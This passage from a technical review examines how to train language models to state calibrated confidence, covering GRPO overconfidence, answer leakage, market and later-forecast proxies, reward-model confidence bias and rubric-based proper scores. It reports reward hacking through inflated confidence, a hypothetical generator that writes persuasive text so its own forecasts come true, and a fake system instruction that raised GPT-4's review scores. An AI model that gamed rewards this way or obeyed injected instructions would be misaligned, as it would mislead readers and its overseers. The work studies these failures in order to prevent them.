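The difference varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}$, or about 0.092. Over $n$ independent claims, the standard error of the average is $0.092/\sqrt n$. For the loss of 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

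$$n=\left(\frac{2\times0.092}{0.01}\right)^2\approx 340$$

For a misreport of size $d$, the same calculation gives $n=16p(1-p)/d^2$. It therefore takes about 1,340 claims to detect an exaggeration of 5 points instead of 10, but only about 40 to detect a writer who states certainty when the true rate is 70%.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether 80% is too high can compare it with the share of claims that proved true, which takes about 84 claims to reach two standard errors. Comparing the scores of 80% and 70% takes more claims, because 70% scores better only if fewer than 75% of the claims prove true.

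Both figures assume independent claims, but twenty claims about one congestion charge will tend to be right or wrong together. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average over the twenty is 4.8 times what it would be with independent claims. The 340 claims then become about 1,600, or 81 arguments about unrelated policies.

A training algorithm updates the model before a difference reaches two standard errors. It makes many small updates that partly cancel out, and it can pool claims of different kinds if the model generalizes between them. The figure of 340 is best read as the scale at which a modest exaggeration starts to be distinguishable from luck.

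### Training on questions from a betting market

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) avoided waiting for outcomes by using events that had already happened. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, picked a random date while each market was open, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and the reward was the negative Brier score. The model saw the questions in chronological order and only once, because a second pass taught it the outcomes. A larger run added machine-written questions, whose number the paper gives as 90,000 in one place and 100,000 in another.

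The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. The ReMax algorithm subtracts a learned baseline from each reward, and its figures combine seven forecasts per question. A forecaster who always stated 50% would score 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
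| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

After training, a small model forecast as well as or slightly better than o1, a much larger commercial model from 2024, but still much worse than the market. It did learn something that market prices did not reflect. In a simulation with one small bet per question, the ReMax model made $52 on a total stake of $433. Almost all the profit came from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%.

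Standard GRPO did badly in this setting. When Turtel and colleagues trained with it and no safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. For example, the model gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with the French president. A modified GRPO reduced that share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but the model sometimes switched into Chinese or wrote gibberish. Penalties for such text reduced both problems in the larger run.

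### Why standard GRPO produces overconfident forecasts

The modified method still subtracts the group's mean reward but no longer divides by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division causes overconfidence when outcomes depend on chance.

To see why, suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model samples a group of two forecasts, one of 80% and one of 70%. Both are scored against the same outcome. The table shows the advantage that GRPO assigns to the 80% forecast under the Brier reward.

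| Outcome | Chance | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.7 | +0.025 | +1 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.3 | −0.075 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.005 | +0.4 |

The division makes every win and loss count the same, so the algorithm favours whichever forecast wins more often. Without it, the overconfident forecast's rare large losses would outweigh its frequent small wins.

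For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive the approximate average advantage of a forecast $q$. With $R(q,a)$ for the reward and $p$ for the true chance, it is

$$\frac{p\,[R(q,1)-\mu_1]}{\sigma_1}+\frac{(1-p)\,[R(q,0)-\mu_0]}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the same statistics if it doesn't. (GRPO adds a tiny constant to each denominator.) When the model's forecasts cluster above 50%, $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$, so the penalty for a failed prediction counts for less than it should.

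When the forecasts lie close together, each standard deviation is proportional to the slope of the reward at that point. The slopes then cancel, and the average push on the forecast is proportional to $2p-1$, regardless of the current forecast. This pushes the forecast up if the event has more than a 50% chance and down if it has less, even past the honest value. This holds for both the Brier score and the log score.

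Bereket and Leskovec saw this in an artificial task with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. With the log score as the reward, GRPO pushed the forecasts in every category to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values permitted. The ECE was 0.24, about what a forecaster who states only 1% and 99% would get if the true rates were spread evenly. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002.

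They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to predict the results of real biology experiments, specifically whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell. The ECE was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division by the standard deviation. PPO and RLOO, which don't use that division either, also reached 0.04. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in all four cases, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem with standard GRPO, because its score on validation questions had started to fall early, and stopping then would have produced a less overconfident model.

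Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the theory to questions with several possible outcomes. If outcome $k$ has probability $p_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of rewards when it occurs, the division steers the model in large groups towards

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j p_j/\sigma_j}$$

again leaving out the tiny constant. For a yes-or-no event with a 70% chance, a model whose forecasts cluster at an honest 70% gets a target of 84%. When its forecasts reach 84%, the target has moved to 93%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

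Ye and colleagues confirmed the harm by training one model with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log score. The division worsened both scores, mainly by harming calibration, and left accuracy about the same.

Leaving out the division takes no extra work, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Damani and colleagues had already done so. An argument generator would probably need the same change even for claims about the past, because if the model can't tell which of its similar claims are true, their outcomes are effectively random to it.

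### More questions, and a reward for trying

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions with the log score and GRPO without the division. An automated system wrote each question from news published before a cutoff date, and a separate model with access to later news determined the outcome. On 293 questions written by people for Metaculus, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and the ECE from 0.22 to 0.10. On 500 machine-written questions, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198 and the ECE from 0.17 to 0.06. A Qwen3 model seven times as large, without this training, had Brier scores of 0.211 and 0.226 on the same sets. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter model did hardly better than it would have by stating 50% every time.

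Chandak and colleagues used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They used language models to generate some 745,000 candidate questions from about 248,000 news articles, then filtered these to 52,183. They trained Qwen3-8B to give an answer and a probability, and compared three rewards.

The first reward was for correctness alone, and the model trained on it scored worse on the team's scoring formula than if it had stated 0% for every answer. The team calls the second reward the Brier score, but it is actually the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, $a-(q-a)^2$. The third adds another point for a right answer, giving $2a-(q-a)^2$.

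The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples with the second reward, but in only about 4% with the third. With the third reward, it also gave more right answers, and its probabilities scored equally well.

The expected rewards explain the difference. Under the second reward, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average if the model states its confidence honestly. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.0025, while "Unknown" earns zero. An honest attempt is still the better choice, so this isn't confidence reward hacking, but the gain is too small for the model to learn much from it. The extra point for a correct answer raises the average to $p+p^2$, or 0.0525 for the same guess, and stating confidence honestly still earns the most.

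The same choice would affect what an argument generator writes about. A 5% chance that a congestion charge bankrupts the bus operator may matter more to a council than a safe prediction about traffic. Training on the second reward would do little to encourage a generator to mention the bankruptcy risk.

On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, the trained model's probabilities scored better than those of OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters. When Ye and colleagues applied the same method to a different model, the Brier score improved on one test set and worsened on another. They suspect that the method's fixed supply of articles caused these mixed results, since the trained model searched for and read less evidence than before training.

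### Keeping the answer out of sight

All this training depends on hiding the outcome from the model. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. The outcome can leak through the inputs, such as an article updated after its publication date, or through the model's earlier training, if the training text covered the event.

Leakage through the inputs is common. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions selected by their filters contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on questions without removing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to rely on answers contained in the questions. They also replaced online search engines, whose date limits are unreliable, with fixed monthly archives, and used only articles published at least a month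 before each event.

The choice of questions can leak the answer too. "Will the council scrap the charge by 2036?" can resolve before 2036 only if the council scraps it. If a developer trained in 2028 on every question resolved so far, all questions of this form would have the answer "yes". Turtel and colleagues therefore restricted their test set to questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

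Leakage through earlier training is harder to rule out. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues state that all their training events came after the model's knowledge cutoff, and their test forecasts start in February 2025. But Chandak and colleagues report that the Qwen3 models have no official cutoff date and that their weights were released in April 2025, so some of the test events may have happened before the model was finished. Memorized news is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because the larger Qwen3 model could have been trained on the same news and still did worse.

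### Training while the events unfold

A developer can avoid both kinds of leakage by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, did this for eight days with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each evening at eight, the models searched the web and forecast the answers to 500 questions due to resolve the next day. One question was whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85 degrees Fahrenheit on a given date. The system stored the full record of each forecast. At half past eight the next evening, it looked up the outcomes, calculated the negative Brier scores and updated the models.

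On this schedule, the models make each new batch of forecasts half an hour before they learn from the previous one. By the time the rewards for a batch arrive, each model has been updated once since making those forecasts, which GRPO can easily handle. With a one-year wait and daily updates, it would have been updated about 365 times.

For all three models, accuracy generally rose over the eight days, and both the Brier score and the ECE improved. Over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% of outcomes weren't available at the scheduled time, and the system discarded those questions. At that rate, eight days would yield only about 2,600 scored questions.

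Discarding late outcomes can bias what a model learns. If a city publishes good traffic figures on time and bad ones late, a model trained only on the timely figures will become too optimistic. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their approach wastes outcomes that arrive later. They also let the models read betting sites, so some of the improvement may come from learning to look up the odds.

### Several forecasts of one event

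Another way to get more training data from each outcome is to have the model forecast the same event several times. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events, all from after the model's release. The model forecast each event on about four dates, each time searching only the news available by then, and received a Brier reward for every forecast once the outcome was known.

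The test covered 230 later events, many with more than two possible outcomes. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors over all of an event's possible outcomes, so the figures are higher than in the other studies. A forecast that spread the probability evenly across the outcomes would score 0.771.

| Training | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| One forecast date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
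| Several dates, with notes carried forward | 49.3% | 0.630 |
| Several dates, starting afresh each time | 50.5% | 0.626 |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with single-date training, it improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the outcome and by 0.072 for those made more than 14 days ahead. This is encouraging for policy arguments, which people write long before the outcomes are known.

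The extra dates don't add outcomes, though. The 3,965 dated forecasts in the training set still depend on 1,028 events, and an election upset counts against every forecast of that election. The number of independent events matters more for the sample-size calculation than the number of forecasts.

Ye and colleagues also separated two skills, finding evidence and turning it into a probability. They gave the same articles to the model before and after training, then gave a single model the articles that each version had found. Better use of the articles improved the Brier score by about 0.06, and better articles improved it by 0.011 to 0.016. So the outcome rewards mostly improved the model's stated probabilities, and did much less to improve its evidence, which is what a reader of an argument can examine.

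### Market prices and later forecasts as stand-ins

If an outcome is years away, a developer could score a claim against next month's price in a betting market. If the stated confidence is $q$ and the later price is $m$, the reward is $-(q-m)^2$, and the writer does best by reporting the price it expects on average. That price equals the writer's honest probability if the market is right on average, given what the writer knows.

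A price is much less noisy than an outcome. Suppose the honest probability is 70% and next month's price will be either 60% or 80%, with equal chances. Stating 80% instead of 70% still worsens the score by 0.01 on average, but the standard deviation of that difference falls from 0.092 with outcomes to 0.02 with prices. We would then need about 16 independent claims to detect the exaggeration at two standard errors, compared with 340 with outcomes.

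However, the writer also learns the market's mistakes. If prices are 5 points too high for some kind of event, the writer will overstate by 5 points, and training on more claims will not correct the error. Lee and colleagues recommend using prices when there are few similar events and outcomes when there are many. For example, if the true chance is 70%, the share of $n$ similar events that happen estimates it with an average squared error of $0.21/n$. A constant price error of 5 points has a squared error of 0.0025, so outcomes become more accurate than prices after about 84 events.

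They also recommend combining prices with outcomes, since a model trained only to match prices can hardly surpass them. In simulated bets by Turtel and colleagues, the model made its profit where it disagreed with the market, and training only on prices would sacrifice that profit.

Most claims in arguments have no market. For these, Lee and colleagues suggest instead using the model's own later forecast, made with more information. They would do this even for questions without firm resolution conditions, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English teaching. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen have studied a similar idea, self-resolving markets, which are betting markets that settle without an outcome.

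Scoring against a later forecaster rests on the same reasoning as scoring against a price. If the later forecaster knows everything the writer knew and more, and reports honestly, the average of the possible later forecasts equals the writer's honest probability. For example, a writer who believes 70% might think the first traffic counts are equally likely to be good or bad, and expect a later forecast of 90% if they are good and 50% if they are bad. Stating 70% then gives the best expected score.

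This fails if the later forecaster copies the writer. If both state 99%, the writer gets a perfect score whatever the truth. Two copies of one model could agree in this way without colluding, because they share the same errors. A developer could guard against this by using a different model as the later forecaster, hiding the writer's number from it, and scoring it on other questions that do resolve.

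| Way round the wait | What the developer has to assume | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Past events, with later information removed | Neither the model nor its sources contain the outcome | The model learns to recall or spot answers |
| Questions that resolve within days | Skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones, and missing outcomes resemble the rest | Confidence in distant claims remains untested |
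| A later market price | The price is right on average, and the writer can't influence it | The writer copies the market's errors |
| A later forecaster | The forecaster knows more, is honest and doesn't copy the writer | The writer earns a reward for agreement |

### From a forecast to an argument about the next ten years

None of these studies trained a model on forecasts of events ten years away. The past-event method would require a question from about 2016 and a model trained on no later text, but current language models are trained on a great deal of text about the decade since. Lee and colleagues propose using questions about older events that models recall poorly, such as how two items compared. A developer could ask which of two towns had the larger fall in traffic after 2016, since a model may recall neither figure.

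Chandak and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about longer horizons. They found that training made forecasts about events up to 2028 more consistent with one another, and a measure of how much a gambler could gain from the contradictions improved by 44%. But there are too few ten-year outcomes to test well whether long-range forecasts are accurate. For example, few cities have had a congestion charge for a decade, and a single recession or pandemic would affect traffic in all of them.

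Training on forecasts also teaches only part of what an argument requires. Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. Bereket and Leskovec warn that their model's calibrated predictions don't necessarily come from careful reasoning about uncertainty. An outcome reward would therefore help with the confidence stated for "traffic will fall", but readers couldn't treat that confidence as support for the reasons given.

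An argument about a future event can also change the outcome it predicts. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the risks of AI forecasting. Suppose a generator honestly gives a 70% chance that the council will keep the charge, for an expected Brier score of 0.21. If a more forceful article would raise the chance to 95%, the generator could write it, honestly state 95%, and lower its expected score to 0.05. The proper scoring rule would then reward persuasion, even though every stated probability was accurate.

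The most practical approach is probably to break a ten-year claim into stages. A writer might give a 90% chance that traffic is lower after one year. If it is, the writer gives a 70% chance that it is still lower after ten years, and otherwise a 20% chance. Together these imply

$$0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.2=0.65$$

After a year, the developer can score the 90% against the traffic counts. The 70% remains untested. If it should have been 50%, the ten-year figure should have been 47% instead of 65%. A forecast made after three or four years of counts could provide an interim check on the 70%, provided the forecaster hasn't simply adopted the writer's number.

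## What quality ratings reward, and how to combine them with a proper score

A proper score doesn't measure whether a text is readable or sticks to the point, so even a developer with plenty of resolved claims will probably want a quality rating too. In theory, a rating that rises with stated confidence makes the writer exaggerate, and the more steeply it rises, the more the writer exaggerates. Experiments have found that real ratings do rise with stated confidence, although part of the effect comes from raters marking down doubt rather than rewarding high confidence.

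### How ratings respond to expressed confidence

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on 183 question-and-answer pairs about capital cities, using 30 common ways of opening the answer. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average. Openings that stressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", scored 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt scored −1.86. A writer trained on this reward model would learn to leave out hedges, but not to add claims of certainty.

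The human preferences behind the reward model show a similar but much weaker pattern. In the datasets used to train it, expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. These counts don't show whether raters disliked hedging itself or the bad answers that came with it. People and models hedge more when they are unsure, so a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject hedged texts more often.

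Leaving out hedges is enough to mislead readers. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the beginning of an assistant's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer themselves. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that stressed certainty. They relied on hedged statements only about 10% of the time.

Overconfidence also did more lasting harm than underconfidence. In a game of 50 questions, the assistant misstated its confidence on five of the first 20. In the later rounds, when its wording was accurate again, people who had seen it sound sure of wrong answers averaged 86%, compared with 98% for people who had seen it hedge right answers. This gives some support to a scoring rule that penalises overstatement more than understatement.

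In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of stated confidence from the quality of the answer. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and attached a random confidence to each answer. The reward models scored the same answer higher with a confidence of 7 to 10 than with 0 to 3, whether it was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse answer had high confidence, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

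These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. The bias may be much larger or smaller in current reward models, so a developer would need to repeat the test on its own model.

### Ratings of written reasons in forecasting tournaments

Testing what raters value requires texts whose accuracy later becomes known. Forecasting tournaments provide them, because participants often write a short rationale for each probability. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 55,463 rationales from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. It measured each forecast's accuracy by how much its Brier score improved on the score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts.

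GPT-4o scored every rationale on 60 reasoning patterns, such as the use of statistics, confirmation bias and extreme confidence. A statistical model then combined the useful patterns into one number. This number had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, compared with 0.06 for older methods of text analysis. No measure of the text could reach a correlation close to 1, because each forecast has only one outcome.

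In the last season, the organisers showed selected rationales as tips to other forecasters who had already forecast the same questions. These forecasters rated each tip's usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting habits. Karvetski and colleagues kept a rationale if it was on a yes-or-no question and had at least ten words and three ratings, which left 5,190 rationales with 58,104 ratings.

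| Feature of the rationale | Correlation with usefulness rating | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average usefulness rating | | 0.07 |
| Combined score for reasoning patterns | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Length (square root of word count) | 0.62 | −0.03 |

Raters seem to favor longer rationales for more than any extra useful facts they contain. In a model that predicted the ratings from length and 50 of the reasoning patterns, length still had the largest weight. A generator trained on these ratings could raise its reward by writing more, without becoming more accurate.

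Disagreement among raters doesn't explain the weak link with accuracy either. Two people's ratings of the same texts had an average correlation of only 0.33, but each text had about eleven ratings. A standard formula puts the reliability of their average at about 0.85, which is fairly consistent.

The comparison between GPT-4o and the human raters isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4o saw both the forecast and the rationale, while the raters saw only the rationale. The raters therefore couldn't judge whether the two agreed, which was the pattern with the largest positive weight in the main analysis. Among the rated texts, extreme confidence had the largest negative weight in predicting accuracy but almost no weight in predicting the ratings. Raters might have penalised it more if they had seen forecasts such as 99%.

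The results also describe only how people rate fairly developed reasons. Rated rationales averaged 133 words, compared with 60 in the main sample, and contained more of the reasoning patterns, though their forecasts were about as accurate. Ratings might track accuracy better in a sample with more one-line guesses, since they tracked it best among the lowest-rated texts. The average accuracy measure rose from −0.10 to −0.05 across the bottom third of ratings, but did not detectably change with rating within the middle and top thirds.

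Human ratings did better in a newer dataset of 42,809 rationales for numerical forecasts that resolved in the summer of 2025. Raters judged how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, slightly better than the 0.16 for the reasoning patterns, and higher ratings went with better accuracy even in the top third. The two datasets differ in their questions, participants and rating instructions, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. It would make sense for a developer to ask raters how much a text helped them with a forecast, as in the newer study, rather than how good the text was.

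### Two corrections to the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two ways to stop a reward model from favouring high confidence. Both work with PPO, an older alternative to GRPO, and neither requires knowing which answers are true.

One correction retrains the reward model. The researchers make two copies of the better answer in each pair, one with high confidence ($h$) and one with low ($l$), and do the same for the worse answer. If $R$ is the reward model's score, $y_c$ the better answer and $y_r$ the worse one, the loss for each pair is

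$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better answer scores higher with high confidence and the worse answer scores higher with low confidence. The ranking of answers without confidences barely changed.

This training only contrasts high confidence levels with low ones, so it doesn't teach the reward model what 60% confidence means. Each pair also shows only which answer is better, so if both are right but one is clumsy, the reward model learns that the clumsy one should have low confidence.

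The other correction leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. A program removes the stated confidence and has the reward model rate what is left. It then compares this rating, $\hat r$, with a running average of recent ratings, $m$. With $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$\hat r+w(\hat r-m)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

and Leng and colleagues set $w=2$. If the average is 1.0, a text rated 1.5 earns 2.0 at full confidence and 1.0 at zero confidence. A text rated 0.5 earns 0 at full confidence and 1.0 at zero.

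The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answering multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8%, 0.21, 0.59 | 41.1%, 0.46, 0.55 |
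| Ordinary rewards, no confidence requested | 76.4%, 0.17, 0.58 | 46.5%, 0.43, 0.54 |
| Ordinary rewards, confidence requested | 77.5%, 0.22, 0.51 | 44.1%, 0.55, 0.52 |
| Retrained reward model | 77.1%, 0.12, 0.56 | 47.0%, 0.40, 0.58 |
| Adjusted reward | 77.0%, 0.05, 0.58 | 44.6%, 0.35, 0.49 |

The third row shows that the model picks up the bias during training. When some prompts asked for a confidence and the ordinary reward model rated the whole response, calibration was worse than after training without such prompts. Both corrections reversed this with little effect on conversational quality. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the model scored 8.00 after ordinary training, 8.05 with the retrained reward model and 7.87 with the adjusted reward.

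But the AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.58 under both corrections. Although the model learned to state lower confidence overall, its confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The adjusted reward isn't a proper score, because it is linear in $q$. A writer maximizes it by reporting 100% if it expects an above-average rating and 0% otherwise. The trained models didn't go that far, perhaps because only a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence. The chosen weight, $w=2$, is the largest that never pays more for worse text. At zero confidence the reward is $\hat r(1-w/2)+mw/2$, which equals $m$ when $w=2$, however bad the text is. With any larger weight, a worse text would earn more. The combined correctness and Brier reward of Damani and colleagues is at the same kind of limit.

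A developer could make the adjustment proper by setting $b=1$ if the rating beats the average and $b=0$ if it doesn't, then subtracting $(q-b)^2$ from the rating. The writer's best report would then be the chance that its argument gets an above-average rating, not the chance that its conclusion is true. On test questions, right answers usually get better ratings. In the older forecasting data, ratings and accuracy were almost unrelated, so a writer trained on that data would have learned to report a confidence that predicted its ratings but said little about its accuracy.

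### Hiding the stated confidence from the rater

A developer who knows which claims proved true can use only the first step of the adjusted reward. A program removes the stated confidences, a person or reward model rates the remaining text, and a proper score grades the confidences separately. Changing a number then can't change the rating, so the rating bonus no longer causes exaggerated numbers.

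A rater who dislikes hedges may still reward a text for wording that sounds certain. One remedy is to have another model rewrite every text in the same plain style before rating, but the rater could then no longer judge the original writing.

Another remedy is to measure how assertive the wording sounds. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) developed an automatic measure of this in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. They had people score 800 texts, including Reddit debates and machine-written arguments, and their measure had less than half the mean squared error of earlier ones. A developer could subtract a penalty when the wording sounds much surer than the stated probability. Assertiveness isn't a probability, so someone would first have to find out how sure readers become at each level of it.

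Hiding the numbers from raters has drawbacks even if the wording is under control. A blind rater can't reward a writer for explaining its doubts well, or notice that most of the argument depends on the weakest claim. Even a blind rating affects which claims the writer chooses, so the developer would still need a correctness reward to keep out popular falsehoods.

### A quality threshold instead of a bonus

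A threshold limits how far a rating can influence the choice of claims. The developer sets a minimum rating $T$, and a text above it earns only the reward for accurate claims. A text below it gets the lowest possible reward. For a single claim with rating $r$,

$$R=\begin{cases}a-(q-a)^2 & \text{if } r\ge T\\ -1 & \text{if } r<T\end{cases}$$

This design doesn't come from a published experiment, but the invented claims about a congestion charge illustrate how it would work. With the rating as a bonus, the truism that the zone contains roads (rated 0.05) scored only slightly lower than the claim that traffic will fall (rated 0.30). With a threshold of 0.25, the truism's rating is too low, so it scores −1. The traffic claim scores 0.81, the claim that shops will gain trade scores 0.25, and the false claim about asthma scores 0, although raters rated it higher than the traffic claim.

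The developer has to set the threshold correctly. If they raised it to 0.4, the traffic claim would fail too, and the best remaining choice would be the claim about shops, which has only an even chance of being true.

The rater must also not see the stated confidence, because a threshold on a rating that rises with it can make exaggeration worse than a rating bonus would. Suppose a claim's rating is $0.4+0.4q$, where $q$ is the stated confidence, and the threshold is 0.7, so the claim passes only if $q$ is at least 75%. A writer that thinks the claim is 30% likely to be true will then state 75%. This adds 0.20 to its expected Brier penalty, but the penalty for failing is far larger. If the same rating were instead added as a bonus to an equally weighted Brier score, the writer would state 50%.

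A threshold fits the older forecasting data well, because ratings there helped only to identify the weakest texts. It fits the 2025 data less well. If higher ratings go with better forecasts across the whole scale, a threshold discards useful information.

The threshold also creates a practical problem when every text in a GRPO group falls below it, because they all earn −1 and the model learns nothing about how to improve. A developer could start with ordinary training on ratings and switch to the threshold once most texts pass. After the switch, though, quality above the threshold would earn no extra reward.

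### Scoring a text on a fixed list of questions

A proper score can include some of what ratings measure. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) does this for students' reviews of each other's homework, treating the instructor's review as the truth. Its method has four steps.

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of all submissions for one assignment and lists the points they raise, such as whether the induction step is correct.
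2. The model marks whether each instructor review is positive or negative on each point. The share of positive marks is the point's base rate.
3. The model marks the student's review as positive, negative or silent on each point.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's marks with the instructor's. Silence counts as stating the base rate.

Their main rule is V-shaped, after the graph of its expected score. If only 20% of submissions have a correct induction step, the rule gives these scores. (They follow the definition in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, because the list of values in the 2024 paper seems to have two entries the wrong way round.)

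| The student's review | Instructor finds the step correct | Instructor finds it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is correct | 1 | 0.375 |
| Says it is wrong | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework scores 0.5 on average whatever the review says, while one who knows the answer averages 0.7 and scores highest for noticing the rarer case. If every submission had the same mark on some point, stating it would score no higher than leaving it out, so padding a review with truisms doesn't help.

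Wu and Hartline prove that the method is proper if the language model reads the reviews correctly and students either know the answer to a point or know only its base rate. They also prove that a student who hasn't seen the homework can't expect to score higher than by answering "I don't know", even if the language model makes mistakes or the review contains text designed to fool it. Direct ratings by GPT-4 lack this protection, and they rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the researchers ended each review with a fake system instruction to give a slightly higher score.

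They tested the method on 628 reviews from three university courses. The table gives the rank correlation of students' average scores with the instructor's ratings of the reviews, followed by the correlation with students' overall course grades.

| Score | Algorithms, first class | Algorithms, second class | Mechanism design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper score, all points | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.32, 0.27 | 0.62, 0.66 |
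| Proper score, two main topics | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.63, 0.59 |
| Direct rating by GPT-4 | 0.84, 0.58 | 0.73, 0.46 | 0.43, 0.43 |
| Instructor's rating | n/a, 0.55 | n/a, 0.48 | n/a, 0.47 |

The second version scores only the two topics with the most points, which keeps easy remarks about length or neatness from counting. In all three classes, it predicted course grades better than the instructor's ratings did. This is relevant to anyone who treats human ratings as the standard, but the classes had only 23, 24 and 12 students, and the researchers compared several versions of the score. The method also needs a capable language model. With GPT-3.5, the correlations with the instructor's ratings in the two algorithms classes fell from 0.65 to 0.18 and 0.11.

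For arguments, the V-shaped rule would be a poor choice because it doesn't reward graded confidence. In the example, a reviewer who is 60% sure that the step is correct and one who is only 25% sure both do best to say flatly that it is, since both are above the base rate of 20%. Students in these classes hardly ever expressed partial confidence, so the rule suited them. An argument generator would need the Brier score in step 4 and, in step 3, a language model that can turn "probably" into a number. Neither paper tests this on text.

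### Choosing the proper rule closest to human ratings

There are many proper rules for the same list of points, and some agree with human ratings better than others. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* describes how to find the closest one. Each point has six adjustable values, one for every combination of what the student says (positive, negative or nothing) and what the instructor finds. A program chooses the values that minimise the squared difference between the total score and the instructor's rating, under three conditions:

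- a student who knows the answer can't do better than to state it;
- a student who knows only the base rate can't do better than to stay silent;
- the total stays between 0 and 1.

The problem is convex, so a program that improves its solution step by step will find the best one. The fitted rule also shows what the instructor cares about. On one assignment, it depended strongly on points about correctness and hardly at all on whether the submission was well structured.

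The experiment used the 516 reviews from the two algorithms classes. The fitted rule's scores correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's ratings of individual reviews, compared with 0.29 for the unfitted rule that averages all points. On the instructor's ten-point scale, the fitted rule had a mean squared error of 1.73, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the average score.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. There were about 23 reviews per assignment, and every point on an assignment's list adds six values to adjust, so the rule could fit noise in the data. The comparison also appears to use the same reviews as the fitting. A fair test would fit the rule on some reviews and measure its agreement on others.

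Fitting a rule to ratings is still an attractive compromise. A rater's bias toward long texts can't directly affect the score, because the score depends only on the marks for each point. The ratings can influence how much each point matters, but they can't make a false mark score higher than a true one for someone who knows the answer.

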